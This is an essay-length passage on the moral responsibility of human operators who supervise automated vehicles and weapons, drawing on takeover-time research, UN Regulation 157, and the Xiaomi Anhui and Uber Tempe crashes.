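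Nelkin has also argued that blameworthiness depends partly on how difficult it would have been to do the right thing, and on how much the person would have had to sacrifice. She thinks that responsiveness to reasons cannot account for this, however finely we measure it. Examples involving operators support her. Two operators might respond equally well to reasons, but one has to take over on an empty motorway in good weather and the other between two lorries in heavy rain. If both fail, the second deserves less blame. So does an operator who could have avoided hitting a pedestrian only by steering into a wall.

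Difficulty is different from a low chance of success. A takeover may demand intense concentration but work for anyone who makes the effort. An operator who does not make that effort has allowed the harm to happen, though the difficulty reduces her blame. Another takeover might only require her to press a pedal, but pressing it would prevent the collision only one time in twenty. If she does nothing, she denies the pedestrian a small chance of escape, and she may deserve blame for that. But the car would probably have hit the pedestrian anyway, so her failure probably did not lead to the injury.

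An operator deserves less blame for a harm if she could have prevented it but would have found it unusually hard. If she had no real chance of preventing it, she deserves no blame for the harm, though she may still be to blame for not trying. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not specify how good a chance has to be to count as real, and the answer probably depends on what a society can fairly ask of the person. It can ask more of a trained safety driver than of Jacinta. Training may make a difficult takeover easier, but even a trained driver is not responsible for failing at an impossible one.

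An operator who had only a slight ability to prevent a harm may still have to justify herself. It may be enough for her to say that she had four seconds to react in heavy rain and did her best.

When two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame, so a harm does not come with a fixed amount of blame to divide. This matters because companies could exploit a sliding scale by giving several supervisors so little control that none of them deserved much blame. Reducing each supervisor's control may reduce her own blame, but it gives us more reason to blame whoever arranged the work so that nobody could prevent the harm.

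### The veto button

A working veto button and enough time to press it do not guarantee meaningful regulative control. Suppose an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and a supervisor has a second and a half to veto each attack. A light shows red if the software rates the target as doubtful and green otherwise. By now she presses the button on red and keeps still on green by reflex. One night the light is green, she keeps still, and the weapon destroys a clinic.

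The supervisor was alert and saw the light, and pressing the button would have saved the clinic, so she had strict regulative control over the attack. But all she knew about the target was the colour of the light, which came from the software she was supposed to check, so her presence added no independent judgement.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, say that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. A person may be able to affect part of a process but lack the information or options to influence what matters. They borrow Horowitz and Scharre's example of someone whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They add that even a person who contributes substantially through intentional actions may not have meaningful control if she lacks the psychological capacity to respond appropriately or is in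 no position to understand what the system can really do.

This case is a problem for the view that regulative control makes guidance control unnecessary. The supervisor could stop the attack, but she could not do so in response to the relevant reasons. The patients in the clinic were an excellent reason to press the button, yet their presence made no difference to what she did. Di Nucci and Nyholm may be right that she does not need guidance control over the weapon, but she needs it over her own decision to intervene, and she lacks it because the task is too fast and she has too little information.

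The operator could have vetoed every attack, but that would not have given her the ability to distinguish this attack from any other during the second and a half when the light was on. If she knew that she couldn't tell a clinic from an ammunition store, she could have decided before her shift to press the button every time, and the clinic would still be standing. She may therefore be answerable for agreeing to work in this way, although refusing might have had serious consequences for her. But that decision would have been about whether to use the weapon at all, rather than about this particular attack.

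In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini see an advantage in asking what kinds and levels of control humans ought to exercise over weapons, instead of trying to draw a precise line between automated and autonomous ones. A supervisor with a veto has some control whether the weapon is called automated or autonomous. To decide whether to use it, she would need a picture of the target and enough time to study it before the weapon fired.

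## How much time a transition demand gives

The weapon supervisor had a second and a half to use her veto. After a transition demand, a driver may have ten seconds or only one. This time budget runs from the demand to the last moment at which she could still prevent the harm. Her takeover time is the time she needs after the demand to begin controlling the car. If it is longer than the time budget, she has no usable opportunity to prevent the harm, however hard she tries. A shorter takeover time gives her a chance, although she may still steer the wrong way.

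### From the alert to a stable car

A woman in a Level 3 car on a motorway might be watching a film on the built-in screen when roadworks block her lane a few hundred metres ahead. The car has to detect that it is approaching a situation it cannot handle. It may detect this late, as Jacinta's car did in the striped shade, or not at all, in which case it makes no demand. At 120 km/h, the car travels 33 metres during each second of delay.

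The car then alerts her, and the type of alert affects how quickly she responds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites an experiment in which people watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to take over after a visual alert, but 1.88 seconds when the alert also included vibration. Spoken alerts can be slow. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in a simulator that announced each takeover with a fifteen-word sentence, which would take about six seconds to say at normal speed.

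The driver also has to notice the alert and believe it. If it comes long before any visible danger, she may ignore it as a false alarm. Regulation 157 is the United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping systems. In the text published by MarkLines, it requires the car to switch off whatever she is watching on its own displays as soon as it issues the demand. This is meant to make the alert harder to miss, but she could still be reading a message on her phone.

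Once she looks up, she has to work out how fast she is going, which lane is blocked, and whether there is a car beside her. She may have her hands on the wheel before she knows which way to turn it. Liang and colleagues report that the time people take to get their hands and feet into position changes little from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

Then she has to choose between braking and changing lanes, which may be harder if she rarely drives. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish skilled behaviour, which needs no conscious attention, from the slower reasoning that people use in unfamiliar situations. Skills deteriorate without practice, so a manoeuvre that was once automatic may later need conscious thought. Yet the designers of Level 3 cars expect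 the human to cope with an emergency as if she had been driving all along. Heikoop and Hagenzieker write that this expectation "appears to be misplaced".

Drivers can get even a simple action wrong. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports 513 takeovers in a simulator where drivers had to press a button to switch to manual mode. The researchers discarded 16 because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button. These drivers had practised the procedure and knew a request was coming.

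Finally, the driver has to bring the car under stable control. People with very little time tend to overreact, and a driver who swerves to avoid the roadworks may hit a car in the next lane.

If the driver does not respond to the transition demand, the system may attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. This can also fail, because another driver may hit a car stopped in a motorway lane, and the fault that prompted the demand may also affect the system's ability to stop safely.

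### The ten-second rule

Regulation 157 came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It covers systems that drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

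For an event that the system can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the Regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop by itself before reaching that point. For an event that it cannot plan for, such as unexpected roadworks, the demand has to come as soon as the system detects the problem. In both cases the system keeps driving while it waits for the human. If she does not take over, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. During the manoeuvre the car should generally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

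At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and, braking at that rate, needs another 160 metres to stop. The system therefore has to recognise its limit from more than half a kilometre away to wait the full ten seconds for the driver to respond and still stop in time.

The ten-second minimum wait has two exceptions. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the minimal risk manoeuvre may start immediately. If a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent it, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself rather than rely on the driver to react. The driver is therefore not guaranteed ten seconds' notice of every danger.

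In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving systems. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put that date about a month after adoption. WAM also reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human and the car must store safety-relevant data.

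The new rules still provide for a human who takes over. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new rule as UN Regulation 185 and notes late changes to its fallback requirements. A guidance proposal from April 2026, also listed there, would allow one class of system to respond to instructions from road-safety agents, presumably including police officers who direct traffic, by transferring control to a "fallback user". Someone in Jacinta's position may therefore still have a duty to take over when the system reaches its limits.

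### How long people take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint measure takeover time from the demand to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. They cite a meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

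The review also covers experiments by Gold, Melcher, Körber and Wu, each with colleagues, which show how much takeover times vary with the car's speed and the time available.

| Experiment | Speed | Time available | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s on average |
| | | 7 s | 2.89 s on average |
| Melcher and colleagues | 100 km/h | 10 s | 1.4 to 6.7 s, median 3.5 s |
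| Körber and colleagues | 120 km/h | 7 s | 1.91 to 4.28 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s on average |
| | | 7 s | 2.98 s on average |
| | | 11 s | 3.47 s on average |
| | | 15 s | 3.08 s on average |

The "time available" in these experiments is longer than the time that matters for responsibility. Researchers typically count the seconds until the car would reach the obstacle at its present speed, but a driver has to start braking well before then. At 100 km/h, a driver who is seven seconds from an obstacle must start braking within about five seconds to stop in time, even if she brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. She may have longer if she can steer around the obstacle.

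Drivers respond faster when they have less time, so a takeover time measured with ten seconds available cannot be applied to an emergency that leaves two. The faster responses are also usually worse. Experiments often give drivers seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still understood the situation poorly with that much time, and Eriksson and Stanton thought it might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

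Liang and colleagues argue that results improve as the driver gets more time, then level off and decline slightly, partly because a very early demand is inconvenient and easy to dismiss. They suggest that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the experiments they compare, the recommended time is about six seconds longer than the average takeover time. A driver who needs 2.65 seconds to start would therefore have nearly nine seconds in total.

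That buffer matters because the first movement of the wheel or pedal only begins the takeover. Azimi and colleagues measured the time from drivers' first input until they had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. On average, this took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. Because these times cover the whole manoeuvre, they don't show that a driver needs 15 seconds to avoid a pedestrian. But they are much longer than the two or three seconds that researchers usually report as takeover time.

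The effects of distraction are unclear. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, a phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds to the average takeover time of younger drivers, while heavy traffic added almost a second. Azimi and colleagues had their drivers either hold a conversation or do a memory task and found no significant effect on how long the manoeuvre took, whereas the type of hazard made much more difference.

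This is weak evidence that distraction is harmless. Azimi and colleagues did not include the time from the request to the first input, when a distracted driver might lose the most time. They also recorded the car's movements only once a second, so they could easily have missed small delays. All these tasks left the drivers' eyes free, unlike reading a message. The drivers may not be good judges of the effect, since they rated their performance higher after the memory task although their control of the car was not significantly better.

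Simulators also differ from roads. Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers in real cars, and Liang and colleagues used the data to calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's figure. But the people in these cars were test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, so the average doesn't show that an ordinary user like Jacinta could take over as quickly.

People in simulators may also respond unusually quickly. In the experiment with the manual-mode button, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after each session began. The drivers were told to respond immediately, and each went through this nine times. A real user may sit through hundreds of uneventful journeys before her first urgent demand. However, the danger in a real emergency might make people react faster than they do in a simulator. The measurements show roughly how long a takeover takes, but they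 can't predict the time in a real emergency to within a few tenths of a second.

### Averages and individuals

An accurate average takeover time can still be misleading. Suppose nine drivers take two seconds each and a tenth takes nine. Their average is 2.7 seconds, so a time budget of three seconds looks sufficient, but the tenth driver needs three times that long. Real takeover times are distributed similarly, with most people fairly close together and some far slower.

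Researchers also leave out some of the worst cases. Azimi and colleagues excluded trials in which they could not identify any control input. This is reasonable for studying how people drive during a takeover, since someone who never takes over has no takeover time. But it makes the results look too favorable as a measure of how many people can be relied on to respond.

Because people vary, we can usually only estimate the probability that a driver would take over within the time budget. A probability of 30 per cent could mean that three drivers in ten always respond in time and the rest never do, or that every driver succeeds on three occasions out of ten. The figures for a group would look the same either way. But in the first case, a particular operator either had a usable opportunity or did not, and we don't know which. In the second, she had a real but poor chance.

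Probably some people are consistently slower to respond than others, and each person is also faster on some occasions than on others. Li and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups. We therefore can't infer much from an operator's age about what she could have done.

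Her own response can be better evidence. If she dropped everything at the alert and began braking after 2.4 seconds, she probably could not have done it in 1.5. If she finished typing a message first, her response time doesn't show how quickly she could have braked. To find out, one would have to compare her with similar people who had the same alert, traffic and time budget, and who put their phones down at once. That comparison would give only a probability that she could have responded in time, even if the car's records established the time budget to a tenth of a second.

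### Jacinta's second and a half

Porter does not give distances or speeds for Jacinta's case, but we can choose some plausible ones. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and detects the child 35 metres ahead. It issues the transition demand immediately and keeps going at the same speed. If Jacinta can brake at 7 metres per second squared, she needs 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves 21.2 metres, which the car covers in about 1.5 seconds.

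In general, if the distance to the hazard is *d*, the speed is *v* and the braking rate is *a*, the time budget for stopping is:

*d/v − v/2a*

The first term is the time until the car would reach the child, here 2.5 seconds. The second term is the time she loses because the car cannot stop instantly, about one second.

Zhang found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A driver who took that long would not have touched the brake before the car hit the child. People respond faster under pressure, but drivers in Wu's experiment who had only three seconds still took an average of 2.07 seconds. If Jacinta began braking after two seconds, she would still hit the child, though at about 35 km/h instead of 50.

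The result depends on what the car does while it waits for Jacinta. In Porter's story it has begun to slow down. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, her time budget increases from 1.5 to 2.6 seconds. If she does nothing, the car still hits the child, at about 26 km/h.

We can turn these time budgets into rough probabilities using results from two groups of drivers in the review. The slower group, Körber's younger drivers in moderate traffic, took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. The faster group, who were watching videos and received both a visual and a vibrating alert, took 1.88 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.80 seconds. We assume that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common in data where a few people are much slower than the rest.

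| What happens | Time budget | Slower group in time | Faster group in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps its speed | 1.5 s | 4% | 36% |
| The car slows gently | 2.6 s | 37% | 85% |
| The demand comes much earlier | 10 s | over 99% | over 99% |

These percentages are only illustrative, and probably too high for Jacinta, because the calculation treats the driver's first input as full braking and uses data from people who were expecting to take over. But they show that about one extra second can turn a hopeless demand into one that many people could meet. Jacinta probably has no real chance if the car keeps its speed, but it is much harder to say whether she has one if the car slows down gently.

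The reassuring figures for a ten-second demand do not apply here, because the car could not have issued one. At 50 km/h it covers 139 metres in ten seconds and needs another 14 metres to stop. It would have had to issue the demand about 150 metres away, while the child was still behind the parked cars. Ten seconds is reasonable for roadworks or the end of a motorway, which a system can often detect in advance, but a car cannot give that much warning when a child runs into the road.

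It is also unclear why the car should have asked Jacinta to take over at all. When it detected the child 35 metres away, it could have stopped by braking at 2.8 metres per second squared, which is less than Regulation 157 allows for a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Regulation does not apply to streets with pedestrians, but if it did, the collision would have counted as imminent after 1.1 seconds, and the car would then have had to make an emergency stop. Jacinta would still have had almost half a second left to act, but she would not have needed to.

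On these figures, a well-designed car would have avoided the child without Jacinta's help. For the car in Porter's story to brake and still hit the child, it must either have braked too weakly or have detected the child later than in this example. Late detection also shortens Jacinta's time budget, and if the car first detects the child less than 13.8 metres away, neither the car nor Jacinta can stop in time. If the car instead braked too weakly, it had time to prevent the injury but did not use it because it was waiting for Jacinta, who probably did not have enough time.

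### A warning in Anhui

A real hand-back can leave the driver very little time. On 29 March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, China. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. The car was using a driver-assistance system that steered and controlled its speed. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline based on data from the car.

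According to the company, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow the car. About a second later, the driver took over, turned the wheel and pressed the brake pedal roughly a third of the way. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

This was a very fast response by the standards of the simulator experiments, but Xiaomi's timeline does not place the collision precisely enough to show whether the driver could have stopped after the warning. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 74 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If the collision came two seconds after the warning, the barrier was at most 64 metres away when the warning sounded, and nobody could have stopped in time. If it came after four seconds, the barrier may have been nearly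 130 metres away, and the driver had up to 1.7 seconds to begin full braking. In that case the driver took over within the time budget but braked too weakly, as someone who had only just noticed the obstacle might well do.

The driver may have been able to act before the warning, however, because this was a Level 2 system and he or she was supposed to be watching the road throughout. Under the UN rules for comparable systems, in the text on EUR-Lex, the system does not completely take over the driving task and the driver remains responsible. A person who saw the barriers from 200 metres away would have had almost four seconds to start braking, even without a warning.

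## Attention when the system gives no warning

The driver in Anhui had at least two seconds' warning, but an automated system can also fail without giving any. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), puts the car's alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

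An operator who gets no transition demand has to notice the failure herself. Her time to react starts when the danger becomes visible, and she can use it only if she is watching.

Even then, the only sign of the failure may be that the car has not braked. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at 70 km/h. If it normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it should start braking about 3.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. If it doesn't, the operator then has less than two seconds before even hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would be too late. An operator who acts sooner will often interrupt a car that was about to brake anyway. According to the NTSB, Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. This left them little time to make sure that they needed to intervene.

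### Why people stop watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is often the hardest part. Bainbridge doubted that even a highly motivated person could pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

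Her evidence came from Norman Mackworth, who had studied why radar operators missed signals. His participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016), a review of driving research, cites Mackworth's work among repeated findings that people are bad at supervisory tasks.

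Complacency is a separate problem, since even an operator who has just started her shift may look away because she has never had to intervene. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable. Lu and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that higher degrees of automation have greater side effects, such as poor human performance when the automation fails.

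One person's experience is a poor basis for such trust. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. Even if none of those trips included a dangerous failure, they would be weak evidence that the car was safe enough to leave unwatched, though they would probably make most people feel safe. A system that failed dangerously on one trip in 25 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 73 trips in a row without such a failure.

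Drivers' habits also change over longer periods. In one study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Mackworth's participants lost attention within a session, but these drivers seem to have learned that they could look away without consequences.

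*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses two interview studies of how operators cope. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some misunderstood the system's check that their hands were on the wheel, and some knowingly bypassed it. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers, who described steering, braking or taking over early because they had learned not to trust the software. These interviews can't show how common each habit is, but they show that some operators stay engaged by intervening without waiting for the system to fail.

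Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that operators carry legal and moral responsibility without the information, training and control they need to manage the risks. This fairly describes a driver who does not understand her car's limits, but it is less convincing for one who deliberately defeats a safeguard designed to keep her attentive.

### One person and several machines

Remote operators have the same difficulty. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that someone supervising a ship from a control centre ashore may miss sensory cues she would have had on board, and may become distracted during long periods of monitoring.

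Remote staff do different jobs at different companies. At Waymo, they give the car information when it requests help, but the car's software keeps control. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to a report by US Senator Markey's office. The office also criticises seven companies for refusing to disclose data, apparently about how often their remote staff intervene. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on human attention.

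If remote operators have to detect failures by watching, they are more likely to miss one when they watch more machines. Suppose an operator looks at ten video feeds in turn, for three seconds each, and one car fails, leaving 2.8 seconds to act. Even if she never tires, she has only about a one in five chance of seeing that car's feed at all in that time. She would also have to recognise the problem and respond in whatever time remained.

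Alerts help, but an operator can receive more than one at a time. If she oversees twenty cars and each needs help 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that another car needs help while she is dealing with the first.

An operator who is monitoring ten cars and watching one screen when a car on another fails is still paying attention. It would be wrong to blame her for inattention unless she ignored an alarm or had no good reason to be watching that screen. The person who assigned her ten cars has more to explain than she does.

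### Whether a lapse is under a person's control

Randolph Clarke's verdict on Sam, the babysitter who forgot his promise, assumes that people can be responsible for forgetting, which is not obvious. Suppose two safety drivers fail to notice the same cyclist. One has her eyes on the road but has started thinking about her daughter's exams, while the other is reading a message on her phone. The daydreamer never decided to stop paying attention. She also could not have knowingly let her attention fade, because noticing that it was fading would probably have brought it back.

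Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that blame for a lapse like this has to trace back to a knowing choice. Zimmerman argues that someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. People do not directly control what they are aware of, so that blame has to come from something she did earlier, such as skipping her training. If she didn't realise that skipping it was wrong, the same question arises about that choice. She is therefore not to blame unless the chain of earlier choices leads back to one she knew was wrong when she made it.

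On this view the daydreamer is blameless unless, for example, she started her shift knowing she was too tired. The driver with the phone chose to look at it, but she is excused too if she sincerely thought a quick glance on an empty road was fine, however foolish that thought was. Many people who read messages at the wheel probably think this. Zimmerman and Levy accept that people are blameworthy much less often than we suppose, but that is a lot to concede about people whose job is to watch the road.

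Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues instead that a person can be blameworthy for failing to notice something if she had the capacity to notice it and a fair opportunity to use that capacity, even if no knowing choice led to the failure. The driver with the phone had both until she looked away. The daydreamer also had the capacity, since she had been watching the road well a minute earlier. It is less clear that she had a fair opportunity if her employer had kept her watching an uneventful road for three hours.

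Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas treat vigilance as a kind of control. They use the word more broadly than psychologists do, to mean the capacity to bring one's commitments to mind when they matter. Remembering on the way home that one promised to buy milk is an example. This capacity works largely without conscious decisions. An experienced driver's thoughts may wander on a straight road and return as she approaches a junction. If they don't return when a cyclist appears, her control has failed on that occasion, but that doesn't mean she had none. Vigilance should have made the driver with the phone stop reading after a second or two.

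Santiago Amaya argues that people can be to blame for slips, even though a slip need not reveal ignorance or bad values. In a slip, a person means to do one thing and does another, as when someone puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. A driver who means to watch the road but looks at a buzzing phone out of habit has slipped, whereas a driver who props up her phone to watch a film is doing what she meant to do. The daydreamer is closer to the first driver, since she too fails to carry out her own intention.

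Capacity-based views seem more plausible because, on these views, someone can't escape blame just by never thinking about the risk. But they also make blame depend on what people can do, and research on vigilance may seem to show that nobody can watch a reliable machine for a whole shift.

An operator who is almost certain to lapse at some point in a shift may still be able to avoid any particular lapse. Suppose she has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying attentive through each ten-second interval. Over an eight-hour shift, she has only about a 6 per cent chance of never lapsing. Her employer should therefore expect a lapse, and would be reckless to rely on her alone. Yet at almost any moment she is very likely to be attentive, which suggests that paying attention is within her power. The case would be different if she lapsed because she involuntarily fell asleep.

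The same facts can therefore count against both the employer and the operator. The operator's blame should depend partly on how long the lapse lasted and whether she helped cause it. A driver whose attention drifts for a second after three dull hours deserves little or no blame.

### Tempe, second by second

Vasquez was sitting in a Volvo SUV that Uber had equipped with its own experimental driving software. Her instructions were to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver's seat.

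| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Began looking down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classified her as a vehicle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
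| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppressed emergency braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
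| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | Steered left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, or about 63 km/h. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The changing labels mattered because the software normally used an object's previous positions to predict its path, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using those positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or, if it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. It never kept one label long enough to detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's training course prepared human operators for this.

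The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then suppress braking for one second, to prevent a false alarm from making the car brake violently and to give the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert her when that second began. After it ended, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not to make the collision less severe.

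On these figures, the suppression probably made only a modest difference. The software could not increase its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum. If it had started braking at once within that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at around 56 km/h. An alert at the same moment would also have come too late, because even under full braking the car needed about as much road to stop as it was covering in 1.1 seconds.

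### What Vasquez could have done

Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the driver's seat. Police later drove the same car along the road at night, and an officer could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed her while the car was rounding a bend, but thinks she would have been in such a driver's normal field of view from 3.9 seconds before impact.

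According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had "2 to 4 seconds" to detect Herzberg and begin to respond. That may be an underestimate, because the calculation seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car would have taken to stop. The formula used for Jacinta's time budget would subtract only about 1.1 seconds, leaving 2.8 seconds from the end of the bend, or 4.5 from the first detection. By either estimate, an operator who was watching with her foot near the brake had a good chance of stopping in time.

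By the time Vasquez looked up, it was almost certainly too late to avoid the collision. She turned the wheel about a second later, which is quick compared with the responses in the takeover experiments. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an autonomous vehicle endangers someone. It is not, but Vasquez would have had more time to respond if she had been watching the road.

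She had also responded to an alert about nineteen minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. The system could get her attention when it detected its own limits, but near the end of the trip it did not detect them until there was no time left.

### What Uber took away

The Volvo came with its own pedestrian-detection system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles an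 hour in the other three. Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems after the crash.

Uber had also removed the second employee from each car in autumn 2017. Before then, one employee watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Afterwards the driver did both, using a tablet. Uber told investigators that this let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people per car. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have made it harder for Vasquez to keep looking down.

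Uber could have known that its operators were not always watching, because a camera recorded them, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Afterwards, Uber installed a system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. That system would have warned Vasquez that she was not paying attention, even though the driving software gave no warning that it was failing.

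### The plea and the disputed phone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Endangerment means exposing someone to a risk, so the plea does not settle whether she was responsible for Herzberg's death.

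The two sides disagreed about what she had been looking at. Phone records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She had told its investigators she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said she had been reading messages from Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on a second phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, she still was not watching the road, but she was at least attending to her employer's business, and Uber would have to explain why it sent messages to someone supervising a moving car.

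Human factors expert Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that 72 routine trips along the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named Vasquez's failure as the probable cause and Uber's as merely contributing. He is right that Uber should have expected its operators to lose concentration. The NTSB itself calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency and says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

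However, her behaviour does not look like an unavoidable loss of vigilance. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down, more than ten minutes in total. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, so she was evidently able to keep returning her eyes to the road. Fatigue does not explain her behaviour either, since she had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and the NTSB found no sign that she was tired.

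On the capacity-based views, Vasquez had enough control over where she looked to be blameworthy for not watching. Amaya's account of slips would not fit someone who streamed a show for the whole trip, though it might fit someone who glanced at a work message out of habit. Zimmerman and Levy would need to know what she was thinking. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, her training covered the rule against phones, and on her way out that night she drove past a poster of a driver staring at one, with the words "It Can Wait". She must have known the rule, but it is much harder to establish whether she thought she was doing wrong each time she looked down.

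She also had the means and the time to prevent the death. She was unaware of the danger because she was looking away, so her unawareness does not excuse her. Uber had left her alone with a task that people do badly and had stopped checking whether she was doing it. These failures may reduce how much blame she deserves, but they do not excuse her either.

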